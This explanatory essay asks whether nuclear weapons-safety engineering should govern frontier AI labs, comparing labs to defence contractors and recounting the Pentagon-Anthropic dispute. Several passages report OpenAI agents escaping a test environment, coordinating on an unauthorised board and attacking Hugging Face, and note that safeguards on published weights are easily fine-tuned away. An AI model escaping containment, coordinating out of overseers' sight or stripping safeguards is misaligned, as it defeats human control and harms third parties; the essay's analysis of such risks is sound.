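# AI labs and defence contractors: should weapons-safety engineering apply to AI development?

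## Three comparisons and the terms they use

Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The few companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are called AI labs. Since about 2023, executives, officials and scholars have regularly compared the labs' work to making nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for governing AI from the nuclear field. The Federation of American Scientists, which builders of the first atomic bombs founded in November 1945, published a later collection of such lessons, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

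Much of the public discussion comparing AI with nuclear weapons concerns treaties and arms races. Less familiar is the engineering that weapons programmes use to prevent unintended detonations. An article in War on the Rocks, a US magazine on defence and strategy, lists safety among the aspects of the nuclear analogy that analysts have neglected. This neglect matters to anyone who writes rules for AI labs or judges whether labs meet them, because engineering rules are the part of the nuclear record that a government could copy most directly. Whether it should copy them depends on exactly what AI has in common with nuclear weapons, and people who compare the two tend to conflate three different claims.

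The weapon comparison is between an AI model and a nuclear weapon. It concerns the object itself, specifically how much harm it can do, how fast, and whether anyone can keep control of it.

The contractor comparison is between an AI lab and a company that builds weapons for the state. The similarity is in their relationship with the state, so the relevant evidence is about who orders the work, who pays for it, who owns the result and who is responsible when it goes wrong.

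Unlike the other two comparisons, the engineering comparison is a recommendation that AI developers use the methods weapons engineers use to prevent accidents. One can test it method by method, because a rule about accident reports may suit an AI lab even though a rule about fireproof casings has no use there.

Objections to "the nuclear analogy" usually apply to only one of these comparisons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, by Kahn and Horowitz, bases its case on AI being a general-purpose technology, which counts against the weapon comparison. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, an opinion piece of October 2026, objects that the US government started and oversaw the whole bomb project, while private firms started the AI one, which counts against the contractor comparison. Neither objection addresses whether, for example, a lab should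 have to show that its safeguards work before it releases a model.

### Engineering rules without the bomb

The engineering comparison can hold even if the other two fail. For example, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the best analogy for AI at its current stage is to cars, airplanes or drugs, which the modern economy needs but which can kill large numbers of people if they are badly designed or operated. He took the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, as his model for a regulator. Airliners need this certification even though they are not weapons, and airlines do not order them to military specifications or hand the finished jets to the state.

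Yet the rules Amodei drew from this modest analogy resemble those of a weapons programme. A qualified third party would test every model above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI system, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks. Labs would have to protect their models from theft, test their defences with mock attacks, and promptly report safety incidents in the four areas. Amodei's case for these rules relies only on the premise that the technology can kill many people if it is badly designed or operated.

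The example supports safety-critical engineering in general, meaning the methods for building any system whose failure can kill, such as aircraft, reactors and weapons. It does not by itself support the stricter rules peculiar to nuclear weapons. Amodei's list contains no figure for how unlikely a catastrophe must be and no rule for designing a barrier that still holds in a fire or a crash. The US nuclear programme has worked out both in detail. Someone who wants to impose rules of that kind on a lab needs a further argument about the size of the possible harm, and the weapon comparison is still useful for making that argument.

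Even if a frontier model were as dangerous as a warhead, the methods that keep warheads safe might not keep the model safe. The War on the Rocks article makes roughly this point: if advanced models are the threat that some experts describe, they deserve the same protection as nuclear weapons, but it is doubtful whether anyone can give that protection to a product that companies sell by distributing it widely. A regulator could therefore use the weapon comparison to decide how much protection a model needs, but would still have to work out how to provide it.

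Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons*, a September 2026 article, considers the engineering comparison on its own. It acknowledges that nuclear technology was more straightforward to regulate because states developed it, whereas private industry is developing AI, but points out that state control did not prevent nuclear accidents. If that is right, the contractor comparison may matter less for safety than it seems, since a government that owns a dangerous technology still has to learn how to handle it.

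### Hazard, risk, safety and surety

Engineers in these fields use several everyday words in narrower senses, and mixing up these senses causes some of the confusion between the three comparisons.

A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm. A gap in the wall around a test environment for AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) is a hazard from the moment it exists, whether or not any agent ever gets through it. Risk adds two quantities to the hazard: how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. In the simplest treatment one multiplies them. An accident that would kill a million people and has a one-in-a-million chance of happening in a given year then carries an expected toll of one death a year,

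0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 1,

which is the same as for a machine that kills one worker every year. Few people would regard the two as equally acceptable. For this reason a programme that deals with catastrophes may set a limit on the probability of the accident itself, and not rely on the product alone.

Reliability is the likelihood that a system does its job when needed. Safety is freedom from unacceptable accidental harm, whether or not the system is doing its job. The two are easy to tell apart in a nuclear weapon. A reliable warhead detonates when the president orders it to, and a safe one does not detonate if the aircraft carrying it burns on a runway. The two goals also conflict, because each extra switch that must close before the weapon can fire makes an accidental detonation less likely but adds a part that could fail and prevent an intended one.

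Reliability and safety are easier to confuse in software, because a program that does what its user wants seems to be working properly. A model that gives correct and complete help to someone making a pathogen is performing very reliably. The OpenAI agents that escaped a sealed test environment in July 2026 and attacked the company Hugging Face were pursuing the task OpenAI had assigned them. A high score on a test of skill is evidence of reliability, and in cases like these it can also be evidence of danger.

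Security is protection against people who mean harm, such as thieves, saboteurs, or insiders who act without permission. An AI lab most needs to protect its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, but the lab still has its own copy, so it may not notice the theft as an air force would notice a missing bomb.

The US nuclear programme uses the word "surety" to cover both safety and security. It means that the weapons "are safe, secure, and under positive control", according to the Defense Department's *Nuclear Matters Handbook*, as quoted in War on the Rocks. Positive control here means that a weapon works only on the order of someone with the authority to give it. AI labs tend to use "safety" for everything from accidents in testing to deliberate misuse by customers, so what a lab calls safety is often closer to what a weapons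 engineer would call surety. The match is imperfect because the nuclear terms divide dangers into accidents and hostile people. An AI agent that finds its own way around a barrier does not fit easily into either category, since no person intended the breach and it was not a random failure of a part.

A defence contractor is a private firm that designs, builds or runs military systems to a government's specification. Such firms do a good deal of nuclear work. A subsidiary of Honeywell runs Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers most of the non-nuclear parts of US warheads, but the government owns the laboratory and the warheads. People who liken an AI lab to a weapons contractor, or complain that it is not one, have in mind this arrangement, in which the state is the owner and a private firm does the work.

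### Who has invoked the bomb, and why

The comparison between AI and nuclear technology predates current models. In 2019, AI Frontiers recounts, Bill Gates named the two as rare examples of technologies that are both promising and dangerous. The comparison became common in 2023. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), leading machine-learning scientists signed a letter that year placing the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, Elon Musk called AI a much higher risk than nuclear weapons, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA inspects civil nuclear plants to check that nobody is diverting material into bombs.

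In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever also proposed an international authority, similar to the IAEA, that could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict how widely a developer deploys them. Later accounts often omit that they meant it only for future systems above a high threshold of capability or computing power. They wrote that the systems of that time posed risks comparable to those of other internet technologies, and they warned against applying such heavy rules to them. The Bulletin notes that Altman also suggested an AI version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power plants. Both models come from civil nuclear energy, and neither agency is responsible for making warheads safe.

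In Washington, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission soon used the comparison with the bomb for the opposite purpose. Its *2024 Report to Congress* put first among its ten key recommendations a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which it defined as systems at least as good as people in every area of thought. The commission asked Congress to authorise multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to have the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of other customers' orders. Neither measure concerns safety. Under this proposal, the labs would become something like weapons contractors because the government had decided to buy AGI from them. Axios (2025), introducing an interview with two of the commissioners, described a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China,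 at a time when the administration and Congress intended to regulate the industry only lightly.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright took up the phrase on 28 February 2025 at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the original project enriched uranium. "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," he said, according to the Nashville radio station WPLN, adding that the United States had to win this race as it had won the last. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) reports his call for more energy production to that end and includes a statement of support from Brockman, by then OpenAI's president. La Nación's *Qué tienen en común la IA y el proyecto Manhattan*, an Argentine newspaper article of September 2026, estimates that the whole wartime project cost about $36 billion in today's dollars and that the AI industry now spends that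 much every 19 days.

The Information reported in August 2026 that Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) had become essential reading at Anthropic, whose staff book club ordered 100 copies and invited the author to speak. Amodei has said that he identifies with Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction and then campaigned to keep it under human control. Rhodes was less convinced of the parallel. He told the reporter that fear of AI reminded him of earlier moral panics over coal and the motor car, and that societies slowly develop legal, moral and cultural controls on a new technology. Someone who accepts that view and rejects the weapon comparison entirely can still want good engineering rules, since they are among the controls he describes.

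Amodei has used the comparison for more than one purpose. The Irish Times (2026) reported in January that he had likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, which is an argument for holding a rival back while the US continues. His June essay contains a similar strategic argument, describing AI as "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so". His most repeated line comes from the same essay. "There may come a time, perhaps relatively soon," he wrote, when the strongest systems look like "weaponizable nuclear materials", and rules stricter than those for aircraft may then be necessary.

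Others often drop the condition when they repeat the line. A *Foreign Affairs* article of September 2026, which the Azerbaijani site Minval published in Russian translation, says only that Amodei describes the most powerful models in those terms. Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, kept the condition when he first cited the essay, in the summer of 2026, but dropped it by his conclusion. In *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Daalder asks why private firms may own a technology that its own builder calls comparable to such a weapon, and argues that states should own it. He suggests that the European Union might buy Anthropic, though he admits the idea sounds outlandish. His argument needs the weapon comparison to be true now, or nearly so, but the sentence he relies on is a forecast. He also slightly overstates the restrictions on nuclear weapons when he writes that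 no private company may build them. Contractors regularly build parts of them, while the state keeps ownership and control.

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human ability, and pause AI development until a federal agency had set rules. Offenders would face twenty years in prison, and their companies would face dissolution. La Nación reports that the sponsors took these penalties from existing ones for unauthorised work on nuclear weapons.

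People have used the same nuclear history to argue for a crash programme, an inspectorate, an export ban, a nationalisation and a prohibition, so we can learn little from the word "nuclear" about what a speaker wants done. We can also learn little from it about engineering, because almost all of these proposals are about who should have the technology and how quickly. They would leave a lab, or a ministry that had taken over a lab, with the same practical problem of how to work on the technology without an accident.

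Weapons-safety programmes break that problem into tasks. Someone has to set a limit on how likely a catastrophe may be, and engineers have to design barriers that stay safe when they fail. The developer must then produce evidence that the system is safe before training or release, and admit outsiders who can inspect the work and stop it. Throughout, it must control its staff, its secrets and, for AI, its model weights. When something goes wrong, it must investigate and learn from it. The sections below first examine the weapon and contractor comparisons on their own merits, then take these tasks in order and consider whether each rule carries over to AI unchanged, with changes or not at all.

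## Is an AI model enough like a weapon?

In the Bulletin article *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) list ten things that nuclear weapons and AI have in common and ten that are true only of AI, and they judge the differences more important. Critics of the weapon comparison often argue this way. But a regulator cannot tell from a list of differences whether a particular rule will work, because a rule usually depends on only one or two features of the thing it governs. The rule that nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon works because a person has to reach the weapon to misuse it. It would work just as well for a freezer of smallpox virus, which has little else in common with a warhead.

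A reader can therefore test a borrowed rule by identifying the feature of the weapon that makes the rule work, then asking whether AI has that feature. If AI has it, the rule can transfer unchanged. If AI lacks it but something else could serve the same purpose, the rule needs changes. If nothing could, a lab might follow the rule exactly without becoming any safer.

### Countable material and copyable software

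IAEA inspectors compare the uranium and plutonium that a country has declared with what they find on site. This works because a nuclear bomb requires one of these materials, both are hard to get, and stealing some reduces the amount left in the store.

A trained model fails the test on the last point. Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a Romanian account of the September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, contrasts bomb materials, which governments can track and count, with AI models, which people can copy, transfer and adapt. Counting a lab's copies of a model would therefore not reveal a theft.

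The chips that train the model are a better match. Klyman and Piliero concede that a bomb and a large language model both need finite physical inputs, and they say the United States and China have more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. Kahn and Horowitz write in AI Frontiers that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. They still deny that chips are a counterpart to plutonium. Smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of Nvidia chips into China despite export controls, Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own, and better algorithms get more out of the same hardware.

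Other researchers are more hopeful. Hatz cites a 2023 study by Baker of how states verified nuclear arms control, which concluded that an AI treaty might be no harder to verify if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments developed the methods early. She also cites Sastry and colleagues, who argued in detail in 2024 for governing AI through computing power but accepted two limits to the comparison with uranium: chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and nothing in the nuclear field resembles the release of a trained model's weights.

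These views conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different stages. Before and during training, a developer needs many chips in one place, and an inspector can count them. After training, an inspector can learn little about who has the model by counting chips. Klyman and Piliero make the same distinction, arguing that restrictions on hardware can limit who builds the most advanced models, but that once a model exists, stopping its spread is close to impossible. The nuclear rule of counting material can therefore be adapted to AI. Counting chips can help a government find out who is training a large model, though less reliably each year as algorithms improve, and it cannot replace protecting the weights.

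### One purpose and many

A nuclear warhead has a single function, so its engineers can name the one event they must prevent, an unintended nuclear detonation, and judge each switch and casing by whether it makes that event less likely. A general-purpose model has no such single event. Klyman and Piliero point out that the same system that helps scientists synthesise new drugs could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and one that writes mass emails for businesses could write disinformation just as easily. AI engineers can still list outcomes to prevent, as Amodei did with his four dangers, but the list will be longer and nobody can be sure it is complete.

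AI's general use also weakens rules that separate peaceful work from military work. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries. According to Klyman and Piliero, these partners receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. They find no equivalent line between peaceful and harmful AI. But the nuclear line is less firm than they make it sound, because a centrifuge plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it enough for a bomb. That is why Iran's plants alarmed other governments for years before Israel and the United States struck them in June 2025. The nuclear rule is workable because all sides agree on how to measure enrichment. AI has no equivalent agreed measurement. The closest is a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do that developers use to decide which safeguards it needs.

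Kahn and Horowitz draw a broader conclusion from AI's general use. They write in AI Frontiers that AI is neither a weapon of mass destruction nor a weapon of any kind, and that time spent on an "IAEA for AI" would be better spent on more practical work. *The Path of Most Resistance*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly places AGI among information technologies, which do not cause damage by blast or impact. It recommends learning from how states controlled, or failed to control, earlier information technologies.

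If Kahn and Horowitz are right, nuclear weapons offer few lessons for a treaty on who may possess AI, but the case for safety engineering is barely affected. The regulators they prefer as examples include the US Food and Drug Administration, which makes drug companies prove their products safe before sale, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air safety. AI's general use does make strict safety rules more disruptive. A rule that takes a warhead out of service for a year disrupts the armed forces, while one that takes a widely used AI model out of service disrupts every hospital, school and business that relies on it. A regulator therefore needs better evidence of danger before acting against the model.

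### Value and harm by degrees

Having even an old, crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world. Kahn and Horowitz contrast nuclear weapons, which a country either has or lacks, with aircraft carriers, electricity and AI, whose value depends on how well they perform. They allow one exception, a superintelligence that gave its maker a lasting lead, but they regard the idea as ambiguous and unproven.

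A ban on possession needs a clear threshold for what counts as possession, and outsiders must be able to tell when someone crosses it. According to an article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, the United States detected the first Soviet nuclear test using weather aircraft fitted with paper filters, which collected radioactive samples in the days and weeks after the explosion. Even then, some senior officials did not believe the result. No comparable signal is likely when someone first runs a superintelligence, according to the article. Rival governments, and perhaps even the developer, might be slow to recognise what had happened.

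Differences of degree are easier to handle in safety rules than in bans. Aviation and drug regulators routinely set limits on quantities that vary continuously, such as an aircraft's weight or the dose in a tablet. For AI, such a limit will go out of date. Klyman and Piliero note that AI is becoming much cheaper, and that many models one generation behind the best are free to download. A rule that covers every model above a fixed level of capability might apply to three companies when a legislature passes it and to thirty soon afterwards.

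Harm from AI may also build up gradually. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's centre for international security (CISAC), says the danger is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. It warns that equating AI with the sudden effects of an attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. The Modern War Institute adds that electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread, whereas Hiroshima immediately showed the world what the bomb could do.

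Slow harm puts less pressure on regulators to act, but it also gives them time to learn from small failures. A rule requiring companies to report accidents might therefore do more good in AI than it does for warheads, where a single failure could destroy a city. Some AI harm could still be sudden, especially harm from a cyberattack, and a regulator who relied entirely on learning from accidents would be unprepared for it.

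### Private builders

Unlike the states that built the bomb, private companies have strong commercial motives. According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, in the translation Minval published, they are developing AI faster than governments can regulate it. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 firms built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two.

This difference rules out nuclear practices that work by command, in which a minister can halt a laboratory because the state owns it. It does not rule out licensing, since private companies run many civil reactors under licence. A more serious obstacle is that developers publish so many models for anyone to use, and a company's licence does not bind a stranger who has downloaded its model. The Modern War Institute observes that the state isolated the scientists of the Manhattan Project, while recent progress in AI owes a great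 deal to openly published models.

### Guarding a thing that companies sell

In her War on the Rocks article *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares AI with nuclear weapons in terms of surety. Nuclear states provide surety by guarding their weapons with soldiers and building in systems that prevent unauthorised use, although many experts think they should do more. The AI business, by contrast, "relies on rapid, widespread distribution and use". Gibbons thinks a model that posed an existential threat would deserve the same surety as a nuclear weapon, but she doubts that anyone can provide it, given how far the models have already spread and how quickly they gain new abilities.

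Nuclear custody is workable because a country can lock its warheads away and still get most of what it built them for. Their main purpose since 1945 has been to deter, which they can do from storage. The strategist Bernard Brodie, quoted by the Modern War Institute, wrote that the military's chief purpose had been to win wars and that from then on it "must be to avert them." But an AI company that locked its best model away would lose the income that pays for the next one.

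Even so, companies can choose not to release a model widely, and some have. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing fake news. Some researchers called this a wise precaution while others were dismissive, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Anthropic had better evidence of danger in April 2026, when it held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding flaws in software. Schneier's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) reports that Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous flagship had managed two. Anthropic gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple. Gibbons calls steps of this kind modest. They do show that a lab can restrict a model it judges too dangerous, though in both cases the company was judging its own product.

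What a company distributes also matters. Most customers of OpenAI or Anthropic never receive a model. They send requests to the company's computers and get answers back, so the company keeps the weights, can watch for misuse and can cut a customer off. This is a weaker form of positive control, and a company that publishes its weights gives up all of it. Klyman and Piliero point out that anyone can then remove the safeguards easily and cheaply by training the model a little further on dangerous data. They doubt that even companies which keep their weights private can offer governments much assurance. Surety rules can therefore be adapted to a model that stays on its developer's computers. For a model with published weights, the company has to apply them before publication, because it cannot control the model afterwards.

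### One decision to use, and many

In the United States only the president can order a nuclear launch. Every authorised use depends on that order, so controls on it can be effective. Gibbons sees a partial likeness in the chief executive of an AI lab, who alone decides whether to release a model that could eventually harm millions. But a launch order kills people directly and within the hour, while a released model does harm through its users' later choices. The *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Gibbons quotes, says that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of so general a capability.

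Gibbons is more troubled by another difference, which is that an AI executive answers to investors and faces none of the checks that apply to the president. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, the cabinet can invoke the 25th Amendment to remove him, and officers can refuse an order that breaks the laws of war. She accepts that these checks may not work well in practice. She wants oversight that applies to every AI company. This remedy passes the feature test at the moment of release, because release is a single decision in which an outsider could have a say. The AI case is easier in one respect, because a company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, whereas nobody can recall a ballistic missile.

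A check on release would not have prevented the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during testing. Gibbons takes the incident as evidence that surety is much easier for nuclear weapons than for advanced AI. A warhead takes no part in its own escape, whereas the agents passed messages to each other on an unauthorised board, formed teams, worked out that they had to leave the test environment to complete their task, and found a weakness that let them do so. The Modern War Institute argues more generally that nuclear security is essentially a matter of controlling people, while AI safety also requires controlling a system that might outwit its makers.

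For an engineer, probably the most important difference is that an AI agent with a task to finish may try one route after another until it gets past a safeguard, whereas a fire does not search for the thinnest part of a warhead's casing. Rules that protect against fires and crashes are designed for dangers that don't search for weaknesses, and are much less effective against one that does. Nuclear programmes also have long experience with thieves and spies, who do search for weaknesses, and the half of surety that deals with them may suit AI agents better than the half that deals with accidents. For the near term, Gibbons asks for stricter test environments. She also thinks it may be necessary to delay public release of more capable models and to put tight limits on AI that improves itself.

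### What Hatz's review defends

Hatz, one of the scholars who study the nuclear precedent, responds to all these differences by arguing that a comparison can be useful even when the two things are not much alike. She bases this argument on the 43 works in her review.

She found the 43 works by searching two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language publications, then following up their reference lists. Her searches paired "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" and "atoms for peace". Each work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear field. She left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendation for AI. These criteria suit her purpose of collecting lessons, but the 43 works are not a fair sample of opinion about the analogy,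 because a work that rejects it in general terms is unlikely to qualify.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. Some study the early years of nuclear technology and the first attempts to control it, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body ownership of all dangerous nuclear activities. Others concern security strategy. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states deter one another from seizing a decisive lead by threatening each other's AI infrastructure. Many propose international bodies and agreements, and the IAEA is both the most popular model for these and the most criticised.

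The remaining area, domestic safety regulation, is the relevant one for anyone writing rules for a lab. Hatz describes it as relatively new and quite optimistic. Writers in this area want developers to show that they keep certain risks below limits fixed in advance. They also want a single external body with a clear mandate, liability rules like those for nuclear operators, and a system for reporting accidents. They draw on the examples of nuclear power stations, airlines, drug companies and banks. They hardly discuss warhead engineering, so their optimism is weak evidence about the stricter methods that the weapons programme developed.

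Across the four areas, Hatz finds three uses of the comparison that do not need close similarity. First, the comparison gives people concepts for thinking about rivalry. For example, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, a Bloomberg Opinion column, Kluth describes the AI race as a game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Second, it provides warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and one of the works concludes that an AI agreement that locked in one country's lead would look just as unfair to its rivals. Third, past bold proposals make bold proposals for AI easier to discuss.

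This is a good defence of studying the bomb, but not of copying its rules. Hatz herself says that transferring a policy directly requires close similarity. One example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that stops anyone without the code from using a nuclear weapon. Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former White House security official, who wants to find "the permissive action link for AI", meaning a safety technology that a country would be glad to see its rivals adopt. The concept is helpful, but the design fails the feature test wherever a model's weights are public. The lock has to be hard to remove, and Klyman and Piliero themselves say that a model's safeguards are easy to remove.

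Hatz's standard for copying a rule may nevertheless be too strict. Airliners and reactors are not closely similar, yet accident reporting improved safety in both because staff notice small failures before large ones and can describe them to others. The two only had to be similar in the feature that the rule depends on. If so, neither the long lists of differences between AI and weapons nor the general defence of analogy settles whether weapons-safety rules should apply to AI, and a regulator has to decide that one rule at a time.

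A rule can pass the test and still be a poor one to copy if it never worked well for nuclear weapons. The *Foreign Affairs* essay in Minval's translation argues that admirers of the nuclear order credit it with results that owed much to superpower pressure, cost and luck. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs because of the expense. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. When an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear weapons.

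These examples count mainly against treaties and crisis diplomacy, the essay's subject, but one can also ask whether an engineering rule prevented accidents or whether none would have happened without it. Governments can at least try to answer that question without an international agreement. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast on nuclear policy, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Safety engineering is part of that domestic work, since a state can impose it on its own weapons or AI companies whatever its rivals do.

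## Is an AI lab enough like a defence contractor?

A government can require a weapons contractor to do safety engineering by writing it into the contract. The contractor agrees because it wants the order and has few other buyers. Whether a government could do the same with an AI lab depends on who the lab's customers are, who writes the specification, who accepts the risk that remains after the engineering work, and who pays if the product fails.

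### One buyer, with written requirements

A company that builds fighter aircraft for the United States has one main customer, and it needs that customer's permission to sell to anyone else. The armed forces decide what the aircraft must do, officials write those requirements into a specification, and the company designs the aircraft to meet it. Government inspectors watch the work in the factory, test crews fly the aircraft, and an official signs for each one the government accepts.

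When the government accepts an item, it takes on ownership and much of the financial risk. Under a standard clause for expensive items, the maker does not have to pay for government property lost after acceptance because of a defect, unless its senior managers acted wilfully or in bad faith.

Every complex weapon still has hazards when it is delivered. Under MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, the contractor's engineers grade the risk of each hazard they could not remove, and a government official must formally accept that risk before anyone uses the system. A programme manager can accept a low or medium risk, but a high one goes to the head of acquisition for the whole military service.

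The state can insist on all this because the contractor depends on it for income. Dubach (2026), in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, a blog essay, estimates that Lockheed Martin earns 92.5% of its revenue from government contracts, against about 5% for OpenAI and 2% for Anthropic. Lockheed's annual report for 2024 gives the US government's share as 73%, with another 26% from foreign customers, so the 92.5% probably includes foreign governments as well. The labs' figures are harder to check, because both were private companies that had published no audited accounts when Dubach wrote. A rough calculation at least fits the one for Anthropic. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year if the Pentagon spent all of it. Dubach puts Anthropic's annualised revenue in February 2026 at about $14 billion, which gives

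100 million / 14,000 million ≈ 0.7%.

Other agencies, and contractors that build Claude into their own products, could plausibly account for the rest. Palantir, a data-analysis company, falls between the two extremes, with 53.7% of its revenue coming from governments, according to Dubach. A software company can therefore depend on the state, but the leading labs were far from doing so in early 2026.

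### A state laboratory under private management

For nuclear weapons, the state goes further and owns the laboratory. In 1949 President Truman asked the telephone company AT&T to take over running the Sandia laboratory, which it did without profit until 1993. A predecessor of Lockheed Martin then took over, and a Honeywell subsidiary replaced Lockheed Martin in 2017. Most of the staff kept their jobs through each change.

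The Energy Department pays the operator's costs and adds a fee. Officials of its National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the warheads, grade the operator every year, and part of the fee can depend on the grade. The operator does not depend for its earnings on selling more warheads or finishing them before a rival, so it loses no sales by reporting a flaw, but it can still lose the contract. The University of California had run the Los Alamos weapons laboratory since 1943. After a series of security and management failures, the government opened the contract to competition, and a consortium that included the university took over in 2006.

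This arrangement lets the state dismiss a laboratory's managers and keep the laboratory. The state can't do this with OpenAI or Anthropic, because their owners control the staff, the computers and the model weights. It would first have to buy the company or build its own laboratory. The arrangement therefore does not transfer to a private lab, but a regulator could still borrow one feature of it by having an outsider judge the managers' safety record and letting that judgement affect what they earn.

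### Labs that write their own specification

Most of the labs' customers are businesses and members of the public, who don't write a specification for the model, so the lab writes its own. According to the federal appeals court opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), Anthropic trains its model Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of principles the company wrote, and disables particular tasks such as helping to make biological weapons. The company tests the result against its own criteria. By releasing the model, it accepts the remaining risk, although much of that risk falls on people who are not its customers.

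The Pentagon can reject a new Claude model, but it has little say in how Anthropic builds it. Before the department uses the model, its officials and outside cloud companies test the model's security and give it prompts that imitate real tasks. They compare its answers with people's answers and with earlier results. Anthropic does not perform or supervise these evaluations. They resemble a contractor's acceptance tests, except that the government did not write a specification for the model first.

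Dubach expects government money to make the labs more like defence contractors. He reports that the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026, up from an AI budget of $1.8 billion the year before. Much of its contracting runs for five years with options to extend, and a supplier is hard to replace once its product is part of a classified network. He is more confident about the direction of this change than its timing. If he is right, the state will gain influence over the labs, and the effect on the safety of their models will depend on what the state demands.

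### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon made such a demand in the winter of 2025–26. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account and sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of versions built for national-security work. The terms permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could select and attack a target by itself. The Pentagon did not object at the time, and it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while these terms were in force.

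In autumn 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work. Or he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

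Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, but gave those that needed to phase it out up to six months. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic. That evening, Dubach recounts, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. The department formalised the designation on 3 March under two statutes.

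The Pentagon said it did not want the forbidden uses. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had no wish to develop weapons that operate "without human involvement". The department objected to a supplier reserving a say in lawful operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception. He also reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei had since confirmed that the company had no objection. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the department, arguing that a vendor with control over lawful uses leaves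 commanders uncertain about a system they depend on. He wrote as a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute and had filed a brief supporting the government.

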